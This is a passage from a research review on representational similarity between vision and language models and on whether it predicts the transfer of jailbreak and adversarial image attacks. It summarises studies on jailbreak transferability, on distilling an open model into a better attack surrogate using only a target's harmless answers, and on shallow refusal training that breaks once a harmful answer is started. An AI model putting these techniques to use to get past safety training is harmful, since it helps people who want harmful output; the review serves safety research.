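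Still, the overfitting account better explains UltraBreak's result. UltraBreak used a single surrogate and left every victim's projector unchanged, yet changing the optimisation was enough to make its image transfer to several models. Misaligned projectors therefore can't be an absolute barrier to transfer. The two accounts may partly describe the same failure, since an image that depends on the quirks of one projector has also overfitted to one model.

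### An experiment that would separate them

The accounts predict that different changes will restore transfer, so a good experiment would vary the projector and the optimisation method separately. Researchers could build several victims with the same encoder and language model as the surrogate. They would train half of the projectors to produce nearly the same vectors as the surrogate's projector on ordinary pictures, and train the other half independently until those models describe pictures equally well. They would then attack the surrogate with the usual objective and with a smoother one, and compare only images that work equally well on the surrogate.

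| | Usual objective | Smoother objective |
|---|---|---|
| Independent projectors | Both accounts predict failure | Transfer would support overfitting |
| Aligned projectors | Transfer would support the projector account | Both accounts predict transfer |

Each victim model would also need a baseline that pairs the same request with an ordinary picture. The smoother objective should be tested without constraints that encourage letter-like shapes, because with them any transfer could come from what the image depicts. A further condition could add those constraints to test that possibility.

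Parts of this experiment have already been done. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* reports that aligning representations restores the transfer of jailbreak images, which supports the projector account. UltraBreak's images transferred without this alignment, but UltraBreak changed the objective and the constraints together and used different models. If images transferred only with both aligned projectors and a smooth objective, both accounts would be partly right. If they transferred in neither of the two deciding cells but did so once they contained recognisable shapes, what the image conveys would matter more than projector alignment or the smoothness of the objective.

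## How similar are the internal representations of separately trained models?

Separately trained models largely represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. The match is closest between models that take the same kind of input. Vision models and language models match on broad categories but much less on detail. Each model uses its own coordinates, although for some pairs of models a rotation roughly converts one model's vectors into the other's.

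### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on one shared representation, even when their data, tasks or kinds of input differ. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and captions are like shadows of the same world, so a model that learns enough from either should recover the same structure. The hypothesis goes further than the "Anna Karenina" scenario described earlier because it includes the claim that the shared representation is a statistical model of reality.

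Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why separately trained models develop similar representations. Each task rules out some representations, so fewer are possible for a model that performs many tasks. Larger models can get closer to the best representation, if there is one, while two small models may end up with different approximations of it. Training also favours simple solutions, and the researchers expect this bias to be stronger in larger models.

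They also prove convergence for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one photograph and one caption. Suppose a model learns which observations tend to occur close together in time. The best such model gives two observations vectors whose dot product is:

$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

The fraction measures how much more often the two observations occur together than they would by chance, and c is a constant. Events occur together equally often whether we record them as photographs or as captions, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarities if both formats recorded the same information. But a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". The researchers accept that such differences limit how far models can converge.

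Huh and colleagues drew their evidence from existing models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more of 19 recognition tasks represented images more similarly to one another. To compare vision with language, the researchers gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked whether both kinds of model represented the same items as similar. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance would give about 0.01. The researchers leave open whether 0.16 reflects a weak match or a strong match obscured by noise.

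### Two measures of similarity

We can't compare two models' vectors directly, because they may differ in how many numbers they contain and in what each number represents. Researchers instead compare how each model's vectors for the same inputs relate to one another.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, the measure behind the 0.16, finds the k inputs closest to input i in each model. If these sets are N₁(i) and N₂(i), the score for that input is:

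$$\frac{|N_1(i)\cap N_2(i)|}{k}$$

If a picture's three nearest neighbours are A, B and C in one model and A, B and D in the other, the overlap is 2/3. The overall score is the average overlap across all inputs. A related measure, intersection over union, divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two sets combined, which gives 2/4 = 0.5. Huh and colleagues mention both measures, but their formula divides by k, the number of neighbours taken from each model, as do the later studies discussed here.

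Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of inputs instead of only the closest ones. For each model, it builds a table of the dot products between all the inputs' vectors, after subtracting the average vector. Calling these tables K and L, the score is the cosine between them:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

Suppose three models each represent a dog, a wolf and a car with a single number:

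| Model | Dog | Wolf | Car | CKA with model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.02 |

Models 1 and 2 both put the dog near the wolf and far from the car, so their similarity score is high. Model 3 puts the dog near the car.

The choice of measure affects the conclusion. Huh and colleagues preferred neighbour overlap partly because CKA had shown only a very weak trend. They argue that models needn't agree on the exact distance between very different things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds the link between performance and similarity only with neighbour overlap, and counts this as evidence against the hypothesis.

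Both measures ignore rotations, because rotating all of a model's vectors doesn't change their lengths or the angles between them. The two networks from the earlier example, which store "dog" and "outdoors" in opposite order, would score 1 on both. So the same vector can mean different things in two models even when their score is high, which matters for attacks on internal vectors.

### Inflated scores

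*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can score higher on CKA even if their representations are unrelated. One reason is that chance similarity grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of test inputs. In Huh and colleagues' setup, some models had up to eight times as many dimensions as inputs. The other reason is that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

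To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and repeated the whole comparison many times. Let τ be the score that shuffled data exceeds only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is:

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.2.

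Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between language performance and CKA fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation with neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian view and say it refines rather than refutes the Platonic hypothesis.

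Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real trend. When a study reports the best match over all layers, the threshold τ changes with the model's size. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and the researchers could predict this drop without comparing the language models with any vision model. When they compared fixed layers instead, at mid-depth or at the end, corrected CKA still rose with size. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge in their overall arrangement. Neighbour overlap still grows after the correction, but it is unclear how much detail it captures.

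### Small test sets

The measured similarity between a vision model and a language model can depend on how many candidates are searched for nearest neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared each input's 10 nearest neighbours in DINOv2 with those in a language model, and found that the overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. In the smaller set, the nearest neighbour of a car may simply be the only other car. With millions of candidates, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in the language model.

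That comparison also changes how close an item must be to count as a neighbour. Ten neighbours make up about 1% of 1,024 candidates, but only one in every 1.5 million candidates in the larger set. When Koepke and colleagues always counted the nearest 1%, the overlap stayed stable. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute the drop at least partly to the change of scale.

But scale alone can't explain the drop, because overlap fell much less between models that take the same kind of input. Pairs such as DINOv2 and CLIP's vision encoder, or two sizes of one language model, still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 with 1 million or 15 million candidates. Models with the same representation would agree at every scale, so Koepke and colleagues' test counts against the strong form of the hypothesis for vision and language, though not against agreement on broad categories.

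They also tested whether the original trend continues in newer language models. Across 55 language models, agreement with DINOv2 levelled off among recent models when performance was measured with reasoning and knowledge tests. The trend partly continued on tests closer to predicting text, which is what language models are trained to do. More detailed captions increased agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in captions explains only part of the disagreement between vision and language models.

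### How training affects agreement

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, identify conditions under which separately trained models must agree. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give two views of the same thing similar vectors, while a second part of its objective stops it from giving everything the same vector. Suppose a vision model learns from pairs of photographs of the same scenes, and a text model learns from pairs of captions of those scenes. If each photograph or caption fully determines its scene, both models face the same mathematical problem: to give matching vectors to the same pairs of scenes. When the solution is unique apart from rotation, the two trained models must satisfy:

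$$f_{\text{image}}(\text{photo of } z) = Q\, f_{\text{text}}(\text{caption of } z)$$

Here z is any scene and Q is a single rotation (or reflection) that applies to all of them.

This proof covers ideal models with unlimited data, and real captions don't determine a scene. The guarantee is also weaker for ordinary language models, which learn to predict the next token. Even under ideal conditions, their training determines the representation only up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch some directions as well as rotate them. Balestriero and LeCun add that the start and continuation of a document share wording as well as a subject, so a language model may use part of its representation for writing style, which has no counterpart in an image.

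Their experiments support the idea that training matters more than size. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters was trained on several descriptions of each of 940 million web images. Its neighbour overlap with DINOv2 was 0.184 on Huh and colleagues' 1,024 items, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times its size. A next-token model trained on the same texts reached 0.111, so the choice of texts can't explain the JEPA's advantage. But these scores come from the small test that Koepke and colleagues criticise, so they don't show agreement in fine detail.

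Vision models also have more similar representations when they learn from similar pairs of images. DINOv2 learned to match different crops of the same photograph. In a test on video clips, its overlap was 0.144 with an image model trained on crops of a single frame and 0.132 with one trained on different frames of the same clip. The difference is small, but it appeared in all three training runs.

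### Translating vectors between models

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) defines the Platonic hypothesis as convergence "up to some transform", which leaves open how complicated the transform may be. Researchers can investigate this by converting vectors from one model to another and checking whether they still work there.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated one text encoder's vectors into another's without any matching examples. They trained a translator on the first encoder's vectors for a million passages and the second encoder's vectors for a million different passages. The translated vectors had to look like real vectors from the second encoder and keep the similarities between passages, and translating them back had to recover the originals. To test the translator, they compared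 each translated vector with the second encoder's vectors for 8,192 passages and checked whether the closest one came from the same passage.

When vectors were translated between encoders built on different base models, the closest vector was the right one in 82 to 100% of cases. Without translation, it almost never was. The encoders must therefore arrange their vectors similarly enough to reveal which ones match. But the translator is a neural network, which is more flexible than a rotation, and the researchers kept the best of several training runs because training was unstable. Accuracy fell to between 1 and 60% on medical records, which differ greatly from the Wikipedia passages used in training. Translation into CLIP's vectors worked at most 35% of the time, and translation out of them at most 72%. Both directions failed almost completely for two of the five other encoders. The CLIP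 test comes closest here to comparing a model trained on images with one trained on text alone, although CLIP was also given only text.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (November 2026) tested whether a rotation is enough to map one language model's internal directions onto another's. For each word, they computed the direction in each model's internal vectors that most increases the model's tendency to output that word. They fitted the rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Pushing a model towards "dog" should have side effects on other words, making "puppy" more likely and "carburetor" less so. The rotated directions had side effects much like those of the second model's own directions, with a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.78 depending on the layer. The best linear map reached 0.78 to 0.85, so the rotation achieved about 92%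 of the best linear map's correlation.

Murphy and Brostow offer a partial explanation. These models rescale each internal vector to a standard length before passing it to the next layer. A model could therefore work equally well in rotated coordinates, but stretching the vectors would change its output. This fixes the angles between vectors within each model but doesn't explain why two models end up with similar angles.

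A rotation also worked from language to vision in some cases. The researchers took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in a language model, rotated it, and added it to the image vectors of Qwen3-VL. Shown a photograph of a dog, Qwen3-VL then answered "elephant". Across many such swaps with four language models, it named the new object 87% of the time, compared with 99% when the researchers used Qwen3-VL's own directions. When they altered only half of a picture made of two dog photographs, it usually reported the new object only in that half.

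Qwen3-VL had learned from images and text together, so the researchers also tested 19 image classifiers that had never received text. Rotated directions from language models multiplied the odds of the intended category by about 20. On a logarithmic scale, this was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. Transfer from classifiers to language models reached 20%. Closely related categories shared about two thirds of the increase, which again suggests that the models agree mainly on broad categories.

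The evidence was weaker for the encoders that matter most here. DINOv2 showed no such agreement with language models. The vision encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2 did, but the agreement disappeared once the researchers removed the part that the accompanying text encoders could explain. The method may not suit these encoders, since they don't output words or categories. Their ordinary activations do agree with those of language models.

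### Shared directions and private detail

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared 25 vision encoders and 19 language models in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. For each pair of models, they reduced the vectors to the same number of dimensions, evened out their spread and used some of the inputs to fit a single rotation aligning the two sets. They then measured two kinds of similarity on the remaining inputs. Position similarity is the cosine between the two models' vectors for the same input. Displacement similarity is the cosine between the two models' steps from one input to another, for example from a picture of a dog to a picture of a cat. They repeated both tests for concepts, representing each by the average vector of many examples.

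| Models compared | Position, single inputs | Displacement, single inputs | Position, concepts | Displacement, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vision encoders | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Two language models | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Vision encoder and language model | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

Displacement similarity was close to zero for untrained networks, so the agreement comes from training. It doesn't depend on learning from captions, because a large DINO model agreed with Llama 3 about as well (0.306) as a large CLIP model did (0.311).

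Shang and colleagues conclude that models share the directions between inputs more than their positions. Part of this difference comes from their method, because each model keeps its own average vector after the rotation, which lowers position similarity but cancels out when one position is subtracted from another. The increase in similarity from single inputs to concepts is more informative. Averaging many pictures of dogs removes the details of each one, and what remains is more similar across models. This fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that models share broad structure, although the two studies use different measures.

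Shang and colleagues also separated the representations into a shared part and a private part. They rotated all the models' representations into common coordinates and ranked the directions by how consistently the models agreed along them. The shared part consists of the directions with the most agreement, so its higher agreement is guaranteed by how it was chosen. But a simple classifier also recognised objects more accurately from the shared part than from a private part of the same size, so the models agree most on information that helps identify objects. Shang and colleagues interpret the private part as the source of abilities particular to each model, such as DINO's ability to capture fine visual detail.

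Further training can make a model's representations less similar to those of its earlier version. When Shang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to classify photographs, displacement similarity to the original CLIP fell from 1.0 to 0.72 in the later layers, while position similarity barely changed. A VLM developer who continues to train a public encoder may therefore change how it arranges images, even if the encoder still resembles the original by some measures.

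### How much agreement is established

The evidence for similarity is strongest among models that take the same kind of input. Koepke and colleagues measured how far models agree on the ranking of all distances between pictures, using a correlation where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was about 0.95 for vision encoders from the same family and about 0.82 between DINOv2 and DINOv3. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51 to 58% of the agreement between two vision encoders. Even when they averaged the pictures in each category, the correlation between vision and language was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision encoders.

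It is well established that vision and language models represent broad categories similarly, but not that they converge on the same detailed representation. Language models have closely matching representations, and a rotation can make many of one model's internal directions usable in another. Vision encoders also share much detail, but how much depends on how they were trained, and current tests don't show that a single rotation makes their vectors interchangeable.

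A recognition attack first has to transfer from one vision encoder to another, so the agreement between vision encoders is more relevant here than the weaker agreement between vision and language (0.16), which most of the debate is about. But these studies measured agreement on ordinary pictures, and two encoders that agree on those may still respond differently to an adversarial image.

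## Does similarity between two models predict whether an attack transfers?

Very high similarity seems to predict transfer for text attacks, which often carry over between near-copies, such as a released model and its fine-tuned versions. For less closely related models, similarity is a poor guide, partly because some models refuse harmful requests far more reliably than others. There is little direct evidence about images.

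### Similar models tend to fall for the same attacks

The largest study, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025), covers only language models. The researchers tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known attack strategies to 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 adversarial prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times, about two million answers in all, and an AI judge rated each one from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and useful).

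The repetition matters because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten ratings ranged all the way from 0 to 1. The researchers define an attack's strength on a model as the average of the ten ratings, and count the attack as a success if the highest rating is at least 0.5.

The similarity score for two models is based on 10,000 harmless instructions given to both. It measures how much each instruction's 100 nearest neighbours in one model overlap with its 100 nearest neighbours in the other, using intersection over union. The instructions were harmless so that the score wouldn't depend on how the models handle refusals.

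Their measure of transfer is called AUROC. Take a prompt p⁺ that succeeded on the target model and a prompt p⁻ that failed on it. AUROC is the probability that p⁺ was the stronger of the two on the source model:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big(\text{strength}_{\text{source}}(p^+) > \text{strength}_{\text{source}}(p^-)\big)$$

A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source does not predict success on the target, and 1 means that it ranks the prompts perfectly. The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs. The researchers averaged the two directions of each pair, which leaves 190 distinct values.

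Among these models, no highly similar pair had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Attacks may transfer between dissimilar models because some of the 33 strategies work better than others on almost any model, so even an unrelated source model can rank the prompts fairly well.

The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues conclude that it strengthens with scale. The evidence for this trend is weak because only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives just 15 pairs. Several of those pairs are closely related, since three of the six models are versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

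Unlike the success rates in earlier sections, AUROC measures how well an attack's strength on the source predicts whether it works on the target. If only 50 of the 10,329 prompts succeeded on a target, but they were the 50 strongest on the source, the AUROC would be 1 even though almost every attack failed. The study therefore shows that similar models tend to be vulnerable to the same attacks, but it doesn't show that attacks succeed more often on similar models. The relationship may also look somewhat stronger than it is, because the researchers measured similarity at the depth that best predicted transfer.

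The same study also appeared as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, which is the source of the earlier comparison between persona and cipher attacks, so the two versions aren't independent evidence.

### Making one model more similar to another

A correlation can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues also tried to make one model more similar to another. They trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They never used the teacher's answers to harmful requests, and they mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals to preserve its safety training.

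In each of three pairs, a student model learned from a teacher model from a different family. Similarity rose most, from 0.28 to 0.42, when the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 learned from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. At 0.42, the two models shared about 59 of an instruction's 100 nearest neighbours, compared with about 44 before training. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. In all three, the attacks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher after training than before.

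The teacher never changed, so its answers to the original 10,329 prompts stayed the same. Training changed only which of those prompts counted as strong on the student. The student may have become a better guide to the teacher's weaknesses. Or the added refusals may have made the student harder to attack, so that only the most powerful prompts still counted as strong, and those would work better on most models. The researchers also optimised new text attacks on each student before and after training, and those optimised after training transferred better. These results make the second explanation less likely but don't rule it out, because the researchers again compared only attacks above a given strength on the student.

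The experiment also doesn't isolate similarity as the cause. A student trained to imitate its teacher's answers also learns the teacher's wording, and perhaps how the teacher distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Either could help attacks transfer. A useful control would be to train the same student on a third model's answers. If attacks then transferred to the original teacher just as well, similarity to that teacher couldn't be the reason.

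As a control, the researchers trained a small Llama model on a larger related model's answers and found that similarity hardly changed. They did not report whether attacks transferred better after this training. If attacks did transfer better, something other than similarity must have been responsible.

The experiment shows that an attacker can make an open model a better surrogate for a target model by using only the target's harmless answers, which a company's safety filters aren't designed to block.

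### Why the correlation reverses across families

*AnchorRep*, by Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (September 2026), seems at first to give stronger support. They optimised strings of text on each of 20 open language models and tried them on the others. For 13 of the models, they then compared the success rates with four measures of similarity on harmful prompts. Six of the 13 are from the Mistral family, five are from the Llama family, and the other two are the Chinese models Qwen and Yi, which they treat as a third family. The table shows rank correlations, where +1 means that attacks always transfer better between more similar models, and −1 means they always transfer worse.

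| Similarity measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | +0.91 | −0.34 |
| How well one model's vectors predict the other's | +0.72 | −0.51 |
| Agreement on the ranking of distances | +0.74 | −0.69 |
| Agreement on how far apart harmful and harmless prompts are | +0.57 | −0.30 |

All four correlations change sign, so the reversal isn't specific to CKA. If a general convergence between models caused transfer, attacks should also transfer more between models from different families when those models are more similar, but they transferred less.

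The full results suggest that both signs come mostly from differences in how readily the models refuse, so they don't show that similarity protects a model. Attacks worked 60 to 82% of the time on NeuralChat, from the Mistral family, no matter which model they came from, but at most 1% of the time on Llama 3. Strings optimised on Llama 2 worked 67% of the time on Zephyr, also from the Mistral family, but 1% of the time on Llama 3.

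Within families, CKA similarity correlates positively with attack success. The Mistral models are nearly identical by CKA and mostly easy to attack, with success rates of 30 to 76% when averaged over both directions of each pair. The Llama models are slightly less similar to one another and mostly harder to attack, with success rates of 1 to 19%. A measure that only distinguished Mistral pairs from all other pairs would reach a correlation of 0.86.

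Across families, the same differences produce a negative correlation between similarity and transfer. The Llama models resemble Qwen and Yi, with a distance agreement of 0.72 to 0.84, but attacks between them succeeded only 8% of the time on average. The Mistral models resemble none of these, with an agreement of 0.08 to 0.14, yet attacks between them and the others succeeded 27% of the time. Most of those successes were attacks on the Mistral models.

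A fairer comparison keeps the target fixed and varies the source. Compared this way, belonging to the same family made almost no difference. Against the six Mistral models, attacks developed on other Mistral models succeeded 48% of the time on average, and attacks developed on the seven models from other families succeeded 44% of the time. Against the five Llama models, the averages were 8% for attacks developed on other Llama models and 9% for those developed on other families.

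Near-copies are again the exception. The Mistral models Starling and OpenChat had a distance agreement of 1.00, and attacks between them succeeded 73% of the time in one direction and 78% in the other. No other model's attacks succeeded more than 58% of the time on either one.

The way the researchers chose and grouped models is also a problem. They left out Hermes 2, a Mistral model, because attacks made on it worked on other Mistral models but attacks made on those models rarely worked on it. They therefore excluded a model based on the outcome they were studying, and including it lowers the CKA correlation within families from 0.91 to 0.78. They also counted Baichuan 2 as a Llama model because it represents prompts much as Llama models do, although it doesn't descend from Llama, so similarity partly determined the families.

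Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer between models because the models share representations. Their AnchorRep defence trains a model to represent harmful prompts differently from how a second model does. But when they removed that part of the training from their Mistral defence and kept the rest, transfer still fell to zero, so reducing similarity was not necessary to stop these attacks.

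The two studies conflict less than they seem to. AUROC measures how well prompts are ranked within one target, so it depends much less on how often that target refuses. Wertheizer and colleagues compared raw success rates across targets, which reflect both similarity and refusal strength. Dividing each success rate by the rate for attacks made directly on the target would reduce this problem, but the ratio is unstable for a model like Llama 3, which resists nearly every attack.

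### Similar models have more in common than their representations

Even with a better measure of transfer, the effect of similarity would be hard to separate from the effects of whatever made the models similar. Two versions of Llama 3 represent prompts similarly because they come from the same developer, but this probably also means they share training data, a tokeniser and much of their safety training, any of which could make attacks transfer.

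Wertheizer and colleagues cite earlier research that found that overlapping training data increases both similarity and transfer. If so, the two could rise together without either causing the other.

The tokeniser, which splits text into the tokens a model reads, could matter too. An optimised string is a particular sequence of tokens that often looks like nonsense. A related model with the same tokeniser receives exactly the same sequence, while a model with a different tokeniser may split the string differently. This probably matters less for attacks written in ordinary sentences, such as those that give the model a persona.

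### Fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses

The evidence is clearer when one model was fine-tuned from the other. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of eight released, safety-trained chat models on five harmless tasks, including general instructions, mathematics and programming. Text attacks developed on a fine-tuned model's parent transferred to it much better than attacks developed on unrelated models. Both sets of attacks had the same target, so differences in refusal strength between targets can't explain the gap.

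Ancestry mattered a lot in Tan and colleagues' test but little among the Mistral models, probably because different developers had tuned the Mistral models separately, with different approaches to safety. Each model in Tan and colleagues' test was a direct continuation of its parent, so it inherited the parent's safety training and its weaknesses.

Tan and colleagues then tested whether the parent's internal vectors can be used to predict which attacks will also work on its fine-tuned descendants. They recorded the parent's vectors for each attack, trained a linear classifier on them, and tested it on a descendant left out of the training. For descendants of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the classifier was right at least about 75% of the time when it used vectors from roughly the 15th layer onward. This held even when the left-out descendant was the only one fine-tuned on mathematics.

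An accuracy of 75% is hard to judge without knowing what share of the attacks transferred. In the researchers' main test, a standard attack transferred to this model's descendants 24% of the time. If the share was the same here, always predicting failure would have been 76% accurate. But accuracy rose with depth, which suggests that the classifiers found useful information.

The researchers also built an attack that uses these predictions to choose its wording. It transferred 76% of the time, averaged over the eight parents, compared with 22% for the standard attack. The new attack also searched for wording differently, so the predictions may not account for the whole gain.

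These results agree with earlier findings that jailbreak images work on near-copies of the attacked VLM and that attacks on internal vectors transfer between fine-tuned copies of one language model. But they concern vulnerabilities inherited from a shared parent model, so they provide little evidence about whether unrelated models become vulnerable to the same attacks as their representations converge.

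### What is known about images

Nearly all of this evidence comes from text attacks on language models. Angell and colleagues list VLMs among the systems that future work should test. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* compared similarity and transfer in VLMs, but it tested only a small set and describes its similarity measures as heuristics that may not be enough to predict transfer.

There is good evidence that vision encoders share structure. A 2026 study compared eight public encoders, all trained on images and captions, by their principal components. These are the directions along which an encoder's vectors vary, ordered from most variation to least. Using the same 1,000 pictures, the researchers took ten components from each encoder and measured how closely they matched another encoder's and how much of that encoder's variation they preserved.

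| Ten components | Match between encoders (0 to 1) | Variation preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | 0.598 | 0.168 |
| Trailing | 0.115 | 0.0035 |
| Random | 0.0095 | 0.0098 |

The encoders agree far more on the leading components than on the trailing ones (0.168 versus 0.0035), though these figures somewhat overstate the difference because trailing components capture very little variation anyway. The leading components preserve about 17 times as much as random directions do.

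The researchers then built a recognition attack that compares images only along the leading components. On seven open VLMs, it succeeded in 94.2% of attempts, where success meant a judge found the VLM's description closer to the target picture than to the original. When they replaced the components with a small network trained to compress the vectors, the attack still succeeded in 90.9% of attempts. The leading components helped, but most of the success didn't depend on them. Because they compared the surrogates only with one another, the analysis can't show whether attacks transfer better to a victim that shares more of these components.

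*One Attack to Fool Them All* has a similar gap. It reports CKA between surrogates and victims, but chooses which layers to attack by comparing each surrogate's layers with that surrogate's final layer. The attack's success therefore doesn't test whether similarity between models predicts transfer.

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether similarity predicts transfer, but on 20 image classifiers rather than vision-language models. None of their 14 attacks had a success rate that correlated consistently with CKA, a measure of similarity, across the networks. There was little variation to explain, since CKA ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57 and ten of the attacks had average success rates between 89% and 94% on other networks. Those averages are higher than the 87% success rate on the networks the attacks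 were made for, which casts doubt on how the study measured success.

Klause and Bunzel also trained a decision tree that predicted the success of some types of attack with over 90% accuracy. Its inputs were the similarity of the two networks and the number of layers in each. But the number of layers nearly identifies a network, and the same networks appeared in the training and test data, so the tree may just have learned which networks are easy to fool.

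*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* comes closest to a direct test on VLMs. The researchers kept a VLM's projector and language model fixed and changed only the vision encoder, comparing ordinary CLIP with three encoders trained to resist adversarial images. Attacks made with ordinary CLIP transferred weakly to the resistant encoders, while attacks made with one resistant encoder transferred better to the others. The resistant encoders were also more alike in where in an image small changes affected them most.

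This supports a link between transfer and similarity in models' sensitivity to small changes, which is different from representational similarity. Two encoders could represent the same photographs as similar and still be sensitive to changes in different places. The shared projector also removes one of the main obstacles to transfer between real products.

No published study seems to measure both representational similarity and transfer across a large set of VLMs. Recognition attacks would suit such a study because models rarely refuse to describe a picture. Researchers could make attacks on many surrogate encoders and check, for each victim, whether attacks from the most similar encoders transfer best. They would also need to mark victims whose encoders descend from a surrogate, since the effect of shared weights could otherwise be mistaken for convergence.

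## Do shared representations make safety fine-tuning brittle?

Ordinary refusal training mainly changes how a language model begins its answers, so refusals are easy to bypass or undo. But there is little evidence that this brittleness comes from models converging on the same representations, and broader training can reduce it. The argument that links the two has four steps:

1. Separately trained models converge on similar representations.
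2. Models with similar representations have the same weaknesses.
3. Safety fine-tuning leaves those representations largely unchanged.
4. Safety-tuned models therefore share failures that more of the same training won't remove.

The first premise is partly true. Models that take the same kind of input represent much of it similarly, while vision and language models share mainly broad categories. The second premise has good evidence only for near-copies, such as a released model and its fine-tuned versions. The rest of the argument depends on what safety fine-tuning changes inside a model.

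### Refusals that are a few words deep

Each token a language model writes depends on the ones before it, so the probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Here h₁ is the first token of the answer and h with subscript >1 is the rest. Training can make the product tiny by lowering only the first factor. The model then almost never starts a harmful answer, but would still finish one once started. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

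One study compared safety-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base versions, which had only been pretrained. On 330 harmful requests, the tuned Llama 2 began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma, the same opening reduced the rate of harmful answers from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models can already continue a refusal, so safety training only has to teach them to begin one.

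The researchers also measured how much the tuned and base versions differ at each position k of a harmful answer y:

$$D_k=\sum_v \pi_{\text{tuned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

The sum covers every possible next token v, and the result is zero if both versions assign the same probabilities. The difference was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. When an answer already contained five tokens of harmful text, the tuned Llama 2 completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time. This is only indirect evidence for the third premise, because it compares the models' outputs, not their internal representations.

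*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why safety training mainly affects the first tokens of a response. Training changes a model most where the model gives the right token a low probability. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest fairly well, so training on the later tokens changes it little. The paper's proof assumes that the base model is almost certain of each later token. In the two Llama models measured, the probability levelled off nearer 0.5, so the real effect is weaker than in the proof. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallow alignment to a training signal that fades at later positions.

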